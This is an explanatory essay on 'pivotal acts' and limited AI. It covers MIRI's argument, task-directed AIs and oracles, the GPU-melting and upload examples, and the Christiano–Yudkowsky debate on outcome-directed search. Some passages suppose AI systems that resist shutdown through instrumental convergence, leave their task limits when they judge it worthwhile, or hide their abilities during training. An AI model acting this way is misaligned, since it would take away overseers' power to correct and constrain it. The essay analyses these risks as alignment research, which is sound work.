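# Pivotal acts and limited AI: can an AI that does one decisive thing be built without steering the world's future?

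## What is a pivotal act, and what would a limited AI be?

In AI alignment, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, most often by preventing anyone from building an AI that causes a global catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He and his colleagues usually had in mind a careful project that would build a very capable AI before anyone else, use it for one decisive job, and leave the larger questions about the future to people, who would then have time to think about them.

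The hope was that an AI that does one thing, or a short list of things, might be much easier to make safe than an AI that looks after the world forever. A limited AI is one that its designers build to do certain things and not others, for the sake of that extra safety. Critics doubt that such an AI could be strong enough for a pivotal act and still be as safe as people want, and they give two reasons. The first is that to plan such an act, the AI must choose its actions by the outcomes they lead to, which is what makes a powerful AI dangerous. The second is that even an obedient AI with a short list of jobs may settle, or help to settle, which future follows.

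### Alignment, and why a small error might matter

The AI in these discussions is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, or superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything. The alignment problem is how to make such systems act on appropriate values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, split it into a normative problem, which values to choose, and a technical problem, how to make sure that an AI acts on the values its designers intended. The alignment target is whatever the designers choose, such as one person's instructions or what humanity would want after long reflection. A pivotal act is attractive partly because it seems to postpone the normative problem. An AI built to do one job may need only an account of that job and of what would count as botching it, whereas an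 AI would need a more or less complete account of what is good to run the world well.

The usual reason for expecting a slightly wrong target to produce very bad results is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Suppose one AI aims to prove as many theorems as possible and another aims to move as much cargo as possible through a port. Both do better with more computers and more money, and both fail if somebody switches them off. Each therefore has a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, though nobody gave it either aim. In a comment on Raemon's LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), one defender of pivotal acts concludes that most goals picked at random would lead an AI to destroy humanity, and cites Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* for the reasoning. The argument is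 about what a sufficiently capable agent would have reason to do, not about what any existing system does.

An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that an AI would be corrigible by default, since being shut down would stop it from achieving almost any goal it might have. Designers would have to build corrigibility in deliberately. Most designs for a limited AI need at least some corrigibility, because operators who cannot stop a task halfway have little power to enforce its limits.

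### A guarded term

Yudkowsky's definition covers more than preventing an AI catastrophe. In Arbital's *Pivotal act* he applies the term to actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can observe such a difference, so the working test is whether an event upsets the gameboard, meaning that it either settles a win for humanity or makes a win so much more likely that the best strategy afterwards is different.

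Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch and should therefore use strictly. The temptation comes when someone shows that a project matters less than its backers had hoped, and the backers reply that it is still "relevant" in some less direct way. Yudkowsky imagines a funder who offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant who would like to write about robotic vehicles and unemployed truck drivers because they can be sure of finishing that paper. The applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link holds, the paper would be one small contribution among many to a large pool of good things, and the situation after publication would be the same as before. Yudkowsky worried that if anything with a non-zero effect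 on the far future counts as pivotal, researchers will spend scarce effort on work that academia would have done anyway.

"Pivotal" used to cover both very good and very bad events, including the building of an AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips. Researchers kept finding that they had no precise word for winning moves, and by late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal" to good events. Bad ones are now called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Older texts may still use the wider sense. It is unclear how many researchers were involved; a commenter on Raemon's post guessed half a dozen, talking in MIRI's office. Raemon first heard the term in discussion in 2020 and saw it spread when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. His impression is that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition.

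Yudkowsky illustrates what the strict sense excludes by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are disastrous. The other cards are ordinary AIs, such as chess programs and trading systems. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Consumers' preference for voice assistants over AGI is therefore no comfort, because a voice assistant is an ordinary card and doesn't stop the dealing. A joker that kept every ace from ever appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though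 Yudkowsky calls the latter highly desirable.

He sorts real achievements the same way. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market are merely useful, because the race to build AGI would continue. A gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of 120 is a borderline case, as is a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. The second is a little surprising, because a regime that worked would seem to stop that race, but presumably he doubted that it would last. His candidates for pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence enough to produce people qualitatively smarter than anyone now alive, and building a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising.

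Nobody has said where the line falls between one percentage point and eighty. Yudkowsky concedes that he would not need the category if people could reliably quantify what each project contributes. This vagueness has led to disputes over the term. Raemon objects to people using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by years or decades, though a commenter replied that a delay can qualify if a second plan uses that time to achieve lasting safety. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about the choice of alignment targets, used "pivotal act" in the title of an essay about an AI that removes all competition but still leaves its owners little time. One reader objected that an act must provide ample time to be pivotal. Another answered with Yudkowsky's example of an AI that copies a team of researchers into fast-running software, which Yudkowsky counts as pivotal even though the researchers might fail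 to solve alignment. Cederborg renamed the essay, and its title now begins *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*.

Cederborg observes in that exchange that people commonly use "pivotal act" as shorthand for shutting down all competing AI projects. But a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense is good by definition, so "humanity needs a pivotal act" means little more than that humanity needs things to go decisively better. The shorthand hides the question of whether shutting down every competing project would be good, when somebody could do it with terrible results.

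### The argument for the proposal

MIRI (2017), in a fundraising appeal, reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People can say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision (to make it practically irreversible) would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to learn and deliberate. That period cannot begin until the acute risk period is over, meaning the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building a misaligned AI. Run forwards, and with premises that Yudkowsky supplies elsewhere, the argument goes like this:

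1. Several actors will become able to build an AI that could cause a global catastrophe, and their number will grow. This step is empirical: it is a forecast about how fast methods and computing power spread.
2. Aligning one's own AI does not stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. As logic this is hard to fault. The argument also needs the empirical claim that aligned AIs, used for ordinary defence, would not contain the misaligned ones.
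3. So somebody must end the acute risk period. This follows from steps 1 and 2, together with the value judgement that humanity should survive and should not have to choose its future in haste.
4. Nobody can end it soon enough without AGI, because AGI will arrive before any other technology that could do the job. This is empirical.
5. An early AGI, if people can use one safely at all, could end the period by automating a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering. This is empirical too.
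6. Each added capability makes an AI harder to align and more dangerous to run. This is again empirical.
7. So the first AGI that anyone builds should be the least demanding one that can end the acute risk period.

MIRI presented the empirical steps as expectations, and its appeal gave little evidence for them but promised more detail later. Some of the steps look stronger than others. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* later gave a somewhat broader version of step 1, which assumes that AIs reliably follow orders. If such AIs can also improve themselves and many groups control them, a vicious owner can order an attack while better people hope for peace. The essay concludes that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if the attempt is risky. This version of the case for acting does not depend on alignment being hard.

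Step 4 seems more vulnerable, because it fails if governments can agree on limits to AI development and enforce them. MIRI's work has since moved in that direction. MIRI (2024) described how it had scaled back its alignment research ambitions while it re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and reported that it was hiring for a technical governance team. This changes where MIRI puts its effort but doesn't affect the argument above. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also disputes who should act. It accepts the need for a large change of course but objects to relying on a single agent for all of it.

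Step 7 depends on what "least demanding" means, and Yudkowsky gives one reading in Arbital's *Minimality principle*. He argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that follow it from destroying the world six months later. He measures danger by the thinking that the plan requires of the AI, not by how many of its physical actions look risky in the ordinary sense. His example of dangerous thinking is searching every possible domain for strategies to reach an end. A cautious design would keep most searches within one domain, make wider searches rare and visible to the programmers, and run each wider search only with positive permission. On this measure, a plan with spectacular machinery could be safer than a quiet one that works by predicting and outmanoeuvring people.

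In the phrase "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" describes only what the AI can do. MIRI later added a warning to its appeal that the phrase does not mean "minimally aligned AGI", and that the builders should both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to the bare minimum. According to the appeal, the builders would also need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, enough of a lead over rivals to spend time on safety, and enough understanding of their system to account for what each part of it was working on. MIRI did not believe in 2017 that any project met all these conditions.

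But the standard of success was low. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He doesn't ask for perfect goals or provable alignment, and he is pessimistic about meeting even this lower standard.

### Sovereigns, task-directed AIs and oracles

A Sovereign AI is a powerful AI that pursues a goal in the world without continuing human direction. Cederborg and Nguyen, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, contrast it with an AI that follows human orders and that people could use to shut down competing projects. The second kind is a task-directed AI, which Yudkowsky describes in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* as a system for carrying out a series of orders from people, each of limited scope. Bostrom calls this a genie. A task has limited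 scope if a bounded amount of effort and resources completes it and further effort does not make the result count as better. If the operators ask for one pink car, the AI paints one car pink and stops, whereas an AI that tried to maximise its success at car-painting would always have a reason to continue.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided that it recognises when an instruction is ambiguous. Its designers can limit its power to what the tasks require, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks are limited in space and time. Finally, its designers need to specify only what counts as doing the task safely. For curing cancer without killing the patients, this is still difficult but may be simpler than specifying everything of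 value. He thinks these advantages together reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". However, a task-directed AI creates a greater moral hazard, because its users face temptation for as long as they have it, while a Sovereign's makers face it chiefly during development.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the size of the gain in a long exchange under the same article. He imagined altering a safe task-directed AI so that it consults a person only occasionally, and otherwise predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. He argued that the altered AI would fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed or if a prediction was wrong, and that the prediction errors that matter are easy to avoid, because no sensible model of a user predicts an order that gets the user killed. Insisting on real instructions would then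 add little safety and impose a heavy burden, because people would have to take part in every medium-term decision. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had assumed the hard part was solved. A system that searches for plans a person would approve may find one that the person would approve by mistake, and predicting that approval perfectly would not make the plan safe. He put the probability that a Sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious task-directed AI at more than 50%. He also kept some probability that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, so that going on to a Sovereign would add only about 1%. In that case, most of the reason for building a limited AI would disappear.

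An oracle only answers questions, perhaps from a restricted list. Yudkowsky classes it as a kind of task-directed AI, since giving an answer is a bounded task. Oracles also show most clearly how limits can make an AI less useful. He describes an oracle that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. An AI would have great difficulty doing harm through such a narrow channel. But nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if people learned it was provable. Advancing mathematics in general does not count, for the same reason that the paper on truck drivers did not.

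Safety alone is trivial to achieve. Google Maps is safe in the relevant sense, and so is Yudkowsky's example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI did that act and not certain other things. A restriction helps only if it removes something dangerous that the act does not need. The question is hard because most interesting acts seem to require general cognitive ability, and most interesting goals can require an arbitrarily complicated account of what people value before an AI can pursue them safely.

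### Outcome-directed reasoning and outcome-implying design

A system is outcome-directed if it chooses its actions based on the states of the world it predicts they will produce. This definition describes how the system works inside, and much ordinary software meets it. For example, a car's route planner predicts the arrival time for each of several routes and picks the route with the earliest. Working perfectly, it gets the driver home fifteen minutes sooner, but it does not determine the long-run future.

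A design is outcome-implying if, when it works as intended, it determines which long-run future follows, however it reasons internally. A vote-counting machine has this property on a small scale. It adds up ballots by a fixed rule, without predicting anything or preferring a candidate. But when three candidates split the vote, who governs the town can depend on which rule officials chose, such as most first preferences or a run-off between the top two. The town can vote again in a few years, but if an AI settled a comparable question for everyone, there might be no later chance to change the rule.

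A simple example shows how a pivotal act can have the second property. Suppose an AI is to shut down all bad AI projects by itself. Cederborg and Nguyen point out that a system which does this reliably must contain some account of which projects are bad, and that whoever supplied the account has already made many decisions about what later AIs may be aligned to. If people make those judgements themselves instead of leaving them to the AI, they can get them wrong. This holds whether the AI searches for plans, imitates human experts or follows a checklist. Proving that the AI never reasons about outcomes would answer the worry about its reasoning but would not change its definition of "bad". Conversely, a task-directed AI whose operators keep every important choice open might still plan its tasks by their outcomes, with all the dangers of instrumental convergence.

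Neither property has a settled name. Writers call outcome-directed systems "consequentialist", "goal-directed" or "optimisers", but don't always use these terms in the same sense. For outcome-implying designs, Cederborg and Nguyen write of accidental lock-in and of having implicitly chosen an alignment target. "Steering the future" can refer to either property, which may be one reason people treat the two objections as one.

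## Which pivotal acts have been proposed, and how capable would the AI have to be?

Most published proposals for a pivotal act are short sketches. Arbital lists three jobs for a limited AI: uploading people and running them at closer to an AI's speed, preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, and designing nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) that would let the operators do one of the other items. It lists human intelligence enhancement separately, so that act might not need an AGI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also suggested progress on alignment itself. The proposals differ a good deal in how much the AI would have to understand about people and in whom they leave in charge.

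### Disabling the world's AI chips

The best-known example is Yudkowsky's "melt all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI systems). In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described an AI that builds tiny self-copying machines, releases them into the open air and uses them only to melt GPUs. Rival projects would then have no chips to train a dangerous AI on, at least until somebody made more.

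The AI would have to invent the machines and make them work in weather, in buildings, and among people who would try to stop them. It would also have to distinguish GPUs from everything else that contains a chip. The operators would have to keep the machines from damaging other things and from copying themselves indefinitely, and keep the AI from using the same technology for anything else. Yudkowsky thinks the number of details makes this act needlessly hard to align. Afterwards, someone would have to decide how long the world should go without GPUs and whether anyone would be exempt. Whoever controlled the AI would presumably make those decisions at first.

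Yudkowsky does not propose melting GPUs. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align but is also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as respectable to discuss. He uses GPUs as a stand-in so that, if somebody is outraged, he can truthfully say he doesn't plan to melt any. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he calls the example a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop somebody else from destroying the world in six months or three years. If it weren't an overestimate, he adds, it would be the least demanding act and therefore the correct answer.

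He also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He asks how a given method would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world, and finds that many clever-sounding methods apply only to systems much too weak for that. The question is useful, but how useful it is depends on how mild the overestimate is. He has not described the act he prefers, so nobody else can compare it with the example.

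### Uploading researchers

An upload is a simulation of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think as that person does. In Yudkowsky's example, the operators ask an AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year:

50 researchers × 10,000 years each = 500,000 researcher-years

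Each upload could work on a problem for 10,000 uninterrupted years in one calendar year. Half a million ordinary researchers could also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in that time, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than a year. Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, there would be between three months and two years in which only a few actors had AGI. Even three months would give each upload 2,500 years.

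But only the thinking speeds up. A laboratory experiment that takes a month would keep each researcher waiting for the equivalent of about 833 years, and so would a month-long training run on computers no faster than ordinary ones. The 500,000 researcher-years would therefore be most useful if people can solve alignment mainly by reasoning, proving things and running small programs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. If he is right, alignment research could speed up by much less than a factor of 10,000.

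Yudkowsky would forbid the AI from modelling human minds in great detail, presumably because an AI that can do so is well placed to manipulate its operators. The AI would also have to develop the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. These restrictions make the task harder. To minimise simulation error, the AI must know which details of brain tissue matter to a person's thinking, and the obvious way to find out is to simulate some brains and see what goes wrong. Yudkowsky simply assumes that the AI finds another way.

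The scans would also be dangerous. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and soon leads to a misaligned AI that works on similar principles. The project would therefore have to guard its data at least as carefully as its AI.

Even if everything worked, the uploaded researchers would still have to solve alignment. They would have what Yudkowsky calls decades or centuries of unrushed research instead of a much shorter, rushed effort, and he thinks this could plausibly make the difference between achieving nearly all of the future's possible value and nearly none of it. Other AI projects would continue in the meantime, so the uploads would have to finish quickly in calendar time and act on what they found. One suggestion is that thousands of uploads could monitor AI projects around the world and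 intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, which would destroy far less property than melting chips.

The uploads would make most of the decisions afterwards, together with whoever owned their computers. People outside could hardly supervise them, because a minute spent answering a question would be about a week for an upload. Even if every upload were honest and well meaning, they might disagree about what to do next.

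### Enhancing human intelligence

The hope behind enhancement, much as with uploading, is presumably that better researchers would be more likely to solve alignment before anyone builds a catastrophic AI. Small gains would not be enough. Arbital does not count an expensive treatment as pivotal if it adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever.

An AI could help enhance human intelligence by working out which changes to genes or brain tissue would raise it and how to make them safely. The operators would want to be sure that these changes did not also alter what the patients cared about. An AI that understood brains this well would probably also know a lot about influencing people. Yudkowsky told Ngo that modelling human psychology in tremendous detail is a more dangerous kind of work for an AI than engineering nanosystems. So although enhancement sounds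 gentler than melting chips, it might require knowledge that he would especially like to keep out of an AI.

Enhancement may also take too long. If the method works only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers will start work about twenty years later, and Yudkowsky expected a window of two years at most. Enhancement could still help if it worked on adults, if it began long before AGI, or if something else held off rival projects. Whoever ran the programme would choose the first patients, and those patients would have a large say in what happened next.

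### Speeding up alignment research

Much of the early conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky concerned an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Ngo thought this might be relatively safe, because the AI would be solving intellectual problems and not trying to achieve things in the world. He found it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it.

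Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would be more dangerous work for an AI than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and model human psychology. He thought that anyone who could get an AI to do this safely should first use a lower level of alignment technology to perform some other pivotal act. Ngo called this a crux for him, meaning that his wider view depended on it.

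They agreed on more when they discussed mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very widely, without ever reasoning as deeply as a person. He said that if aliens would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, there would be a plausible but uncertain way to save the world. Alignment research is different because people have to understand and judge the results, which no computer can check, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to plan experiments, which means searching for setups whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

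Ngo then suggested that an AI could do science on data that other people had collected, such as results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be safer than active science, but he couldn't think of any pivotal act that used only that ability.

Speeding up alignment research seems to leave more decisions to people than the other candidates do. The AI produces a result, and people decide whether to believe it and what to build with it. That is an advantage only if they can tell good research from bad. They also need a way to deal with developers who ignore the result.

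### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky has long used a much smaller task to illustrate the kind of control a pivotal act would require. The operators ask an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a particular plate and then do nothing else.

Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that did it would have to be very capable, and would probably have to invent something like nanotechnology. If it makes the strawberries it was asked for, its designers have pointed it at a goal of their choosing. If it then stops, having done no harm and gathered no resources for later, they have also limited a powerful system. Defenders of pivotal acts think that ending the acute risk period would be roughly as hard as this, and far easier than building a Sovereign AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. Such control would be brittle,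 because the operators would still have to choose each task and procedure with care. It also wouldn't save anyone unless somebody applied it to a task that mattered.

Some critics of the test complain that "nothing else" has no clear meaning. The atoms for the second strawberry must come from somewhere, and even a simulation uses electricity. Defenders reply that the operators could put all the materials in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and require that the AI not steer the large-scale state of the world outside. One proposed substitute is a robot that enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. Its limits are easier to check, but a person could make the coffee by remote control, so success would tell us little about controlling an AI that does what people cannot.

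Another complaint is that the test could be harder than the real problem. An AI that cared about people might not be willing to stop after making its strawberries while somebody dies every second and other AI projects move closer to disaster. It would fail the test because its values were good, which seems a fair reason not to use the test on a Sovereign AI. But the operators of a task-directed AI are relying on its limits, not its judgement. If it leaves the stadium to save lives, the limits have failed, and the operators would be unwise to count on its motives being as good next time.

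### Why there might be no weak pivotal act

Most proposals that give the AI a definite job have it do something that nobody can do today. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, argues that people should expect this. He calls a system passively safe if it is too weak to be dangerous. Such a system would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. A "pivotal weak act" would be something that a passively safe AI could do and that would stop every other project, but that people could not already do without the AI.

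Yudkowsky says nobody has found such an act because none exists. People cannot stop all dangerous AI projects now because some of the people running them do not want to stop and are about as capable as their opponents. An AI that could change this would have to do things its operators were not close to working out themselves. An AI that can do such things is no longer weak enough to be safe for that reason. He compares it to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its designers' precautions work.

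The operators therefore cannot make the AI safe by checking its plan, because a plan that relies on discoveries they haven't made may have effects they can't foresee. They also can't let it practise the act itself. An AI can play millions of games of Go and lose most of them harmlessly, but it can't make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because other people would notice. Its good behaviour has to carry over from safe training tasks to one it has never done before, where failure could kill everyone.

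The argument seems strongest against proposals that leave out how they would affect a rival. Yudkowsky's example is a language model that improves public debate by making scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Such a model might be pleasant to have, but a careless developer could ignore it.

The argument is weaker in one step, because people often lack the labour to do something rather than the ideas. Programmers know how to replace a lot of insecure software, for example, but there is too much of it. A million copies of a competent but unremarkable AI programmer might get through the work without discovering anything that would surprise their operators. Better software would not by itself stop anyone from training a misaligned AI, so this is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, and a million copies might not be passively safe either. But the example suggests that some of the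 necessary power could come from quantity, and that people might be able to check much of the work as it went along.

### Christiano's reply: many useful systems

Christiano rejects the demand for a single act, arguing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger without any of them doing anything pivotal. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs already run the profitable businesses and have found the obvious weaknesses in computer systems, a new misaligned AI has fewer easy ways to gain power.

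This depends on AI becoming very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which Christiano thinks will happen. He expects AIs to help a little with generating ideas and finding problems in them well before any AI can double the pace of AI research. By the time an AI can do that, he says, AIs should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also expects any AI that can design molecular machines to have had predecessors that did slightly less impressive things. He doubts those predecessors could hide their abilities, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things and training would select against any that held back.

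He also answers the points about practice and checking. He thinks developers will probably train AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine their abilities in large projects, which would at first involve many people, so no single AI would have to go directly from playing Go to nanotechnology. He also says that verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research, so people may be able to check alignment proposals that they could not have invented.

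Ordinary experience supports that last claim well, but most of that experience involves colleagues who are trying to get things right. A reviewer may catch an honest mistake in a design and still miss a flaw that someone cleverer has hidden on purpose. Yudkowsky makes this objection, pointing out that nobody could guarantee the plans of a hostile human as intelligent as themselves. Christiano's argument therefore looks stronger for work that people can divide into small pieces and test separately than for a complete plan that has to succeed the first time.

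Christiano agrees that AIs could go from doing a tiny part of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, and that alignment may turn out to be very hard. He also grants that faster research doesn't make the problem go away. But he claims that the period when AIs are useful but not yet catastrophic will be productive, and that looking for one decisive act misleads AI laboratories about what they should be doing. He also objects on political grounds that an AI laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers would have enough to dictate a new world order. He says that he states most of his disagreements without argument.

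### Can ordinary defence hold?

Even if limited AIs are very useful, they may not be able to contain a misaligned AI that somebody else has built. A defending AI may be at a disadvantage even if it is as intelligent as the attacker. Its owners will probably obey the law, and they may have to persuade electricity companies and armed forces to give it access to their systems, whereas an attacker wouldn't ask for permission. Those organisations would be sensible to refuse until they trusted the defending AI. Intelligence also can't remove every delay. Researchers might design a vaccine in a day, but somebody still has to test it, make it and persuade people to take it.

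The number of developers also matters. Suppose the first careful developer offers everyone else a safe design, and each of twelve other developers independently has a 95% chance of accepting it. The chance that all twelve accept is only about 54%. With fifty developers, it is about 8%. These figures are invented, and real developers would influence each other, but the example shows why a safe design that most developers adopt might not be enough when a single refusal can be fatal.

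*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes an attack that improved network security would not prevent. Somebody orders an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and use them to make itself more intelligent until it finds a weapon that works. To stop this, defenders would have to know what was happening in a great many physical places.

On the other hand, defenders might have a long lead. A year could be enough for aligned AIs to build sensors for new pathogens, harden the food supply and watch for unusual purchases of laboratory equipment, all locally and legally. With a larger lead, an aligned AGI might build so much industry and military equipment that later AIs could never catch up, perhaps by expanding into space without entering any other country's territory. That last plan is defensive, but it would need about as much power as the acts on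 Yudkowsky's list, or more.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because the former leaves open what form the defence would take. But the review keeps the requirement that matters most to Yudkowsky, which is that people must align an AI capable enough to be used in such a system. If Christiano is right, many moderately capable AIs could meet that requirement together, and people could learn from their failures along the way. But if attackers have a big enough advantage, the defence will need something close to the power Yudkowsky describes.

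### What the capabilities of 2025 and 2026 suggest

AI systems improved rapidly in the four years after this exchange, and by 2026 they were clearly useful without being vastly superhuman. This gives Christiano some support, but it doesn't show whether such systems can end the acute risk period.

Mathematics is the clearest case, since Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it in advance. AI systems have begun to produce new results, including some with proofs that a computer can check. Both men thought that something like this might be possible without disaster. Yudkowsky objected that no theorem would save the world, and none has so far. Ngo had in mind a narrow mathematician, but most of these results have come from general models that can also write software. This fits an analogy Yudkowsky used in the same conversation, that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't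 drive blue ones.

AIs now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, while people choose the questions and often step in. Ngo had imagined an AI that was good at science over such periods but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month. The resemblance gives some support to his view that useful research might not require the most dangerous abilities. But a few years of useful and survivable systems would also fit Yudkowsky's view, since he expected a phase of roughly human-level AGI to last less than five years. The AIs' help also speeds up work on more capable AIs, so alignment research gains on the danger only if it gets a large enough share of that help.

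Cyber security is harder to interpret. An AI that can find flaws in software can help defenders fix them, much as Christiano hoped, but it can also help attackers exploit them before they are fixed. Current systems can do both, but are nowhere near able to melt the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky's dilemma contrasts an AI that is safe because it is weak with one strong enough to end the acute risk period. An AI that can break into real networks may be neither. There could be a wide range of such systems, too capable for anyone to rely on their weakness for safety but not capable enough for a pivotal act.

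## Must an AI that can plan a pivotal act steer towards outcomes?

Suppose Yudkowsky is right that only an AI much more capable than people could perform a pivotal act. Its designers might still hope to build it as a planning tool, which works out what to do but has no stake in what happens. In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky kept returning to this possibility. Yudkowsky's case against it goes roughly like this:

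1. The act is hard, and nobody yet knows how to do it.
2. To find a plan that would work, something has to search through many possible plans and keep those that it predicts will lead to the required result.
3. Such a search is outcome-directed, whatever people call the system that runs it and whoever carries out the plan.
4. A strong search tends to favour plans that secure resources and prevent interference, because those plans are more likely to reach the result.

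The steps don't appear in this order in the conversations. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person gets stuck.

People who accept the argument often conclude that the AI will want things, but "want" could mean several things here. When an army officer draws up a plan to capture a hill, the plan aims at a result, since every part of it is there to get soldiers to the top. But the officer may not prefer that result, because the plan may be an exercise about an imaginary country. And an officer who does want the hill may want nothing more once the battle is over. Similarly, an AI's plans could aim at a result it doesn't prefer, and an AI could prefer the result of its task without caring about anything beyond the task.

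### How hard is the act?

Yudkowsky judges the danger by how hard an AI has to work to find its plan. He told Richard Ngo that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world. It would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" and leave all the work to Ngo. Yudkowsky applies his argument against weak pivotal acts to any AI that only gives broad advice. If the advice was hard to find, the AI needed the ability to understand many complicated things about the world and find a way through them accurately, and that ability is what worries him.

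Ngo was less sure that the work has to be so hard. He suggested monitoring every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing, or producing arguments or demonstrations that would scare the main decision-makers into holding back progress. He predicted that Yudkowsky wouldn't find these pivotal enough, and chose not to spend the conversation on geopolitics. Both ideas depend on governments cooperating, but neither obviously requires an AI that can invent molecular machines. If either would work, a much weaker search might be enough, so the rest of the argument is mainly a problem for people who already accept that there is no weak pivotal act.

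### Why finding a plan takes a search

A formula makes the outcome-directed search that worries Yudkowsky more precise. Let P(o | a) be the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and let u(o) be the score of that outcome. The search looks for an action that makes this sum, taken over all possible outcomes, as large as it can:

Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The action may be a whole plan. The score can be very simple, such as 1 if every GPU has melted and nobody has died, and 0 otherwise. But the world is complicated, so an action that scores 1 may have to be complicated too.

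This is also why Yudkowsky doubts that rules could replace the search. Ngo had suggested that a mind might follow rules as naturally as it pursues outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A hunter-gatherer can look at a new valley and work out how to get food there. Regulations that did equally well would need a rule for every valley, and whoever wrote them would have had to search in advance for the actions that lead to food. Nobody can write such rules for a pivotal act if nobody knows how to perform one.

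Ngo pointed out that some impressive thinking doesn't seem to involve a search. His example was the visual cortex, which recognises objects by what he would call pattern recognition. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it was no coincidence that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. A cat also has to move its limbs in a way that catches the mouse. Evolution and the cat's own failures have gradually adjusted its brain until the patterns stored there produce movements that catch mice. The cat probably doesn't imagine several plans and compare them, and someone who inspected every neuron for a search might not find one.

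The cat shows that a system can be outcome-directed without any visible planning, because training can do much of the searching in advance. But such a system can be limited. Cats catch mice in conditions like those in which they evolved and learned, but they don't design mousetraps. A pivotal act is new, so the AI would presumably have to do much of the searching itself.

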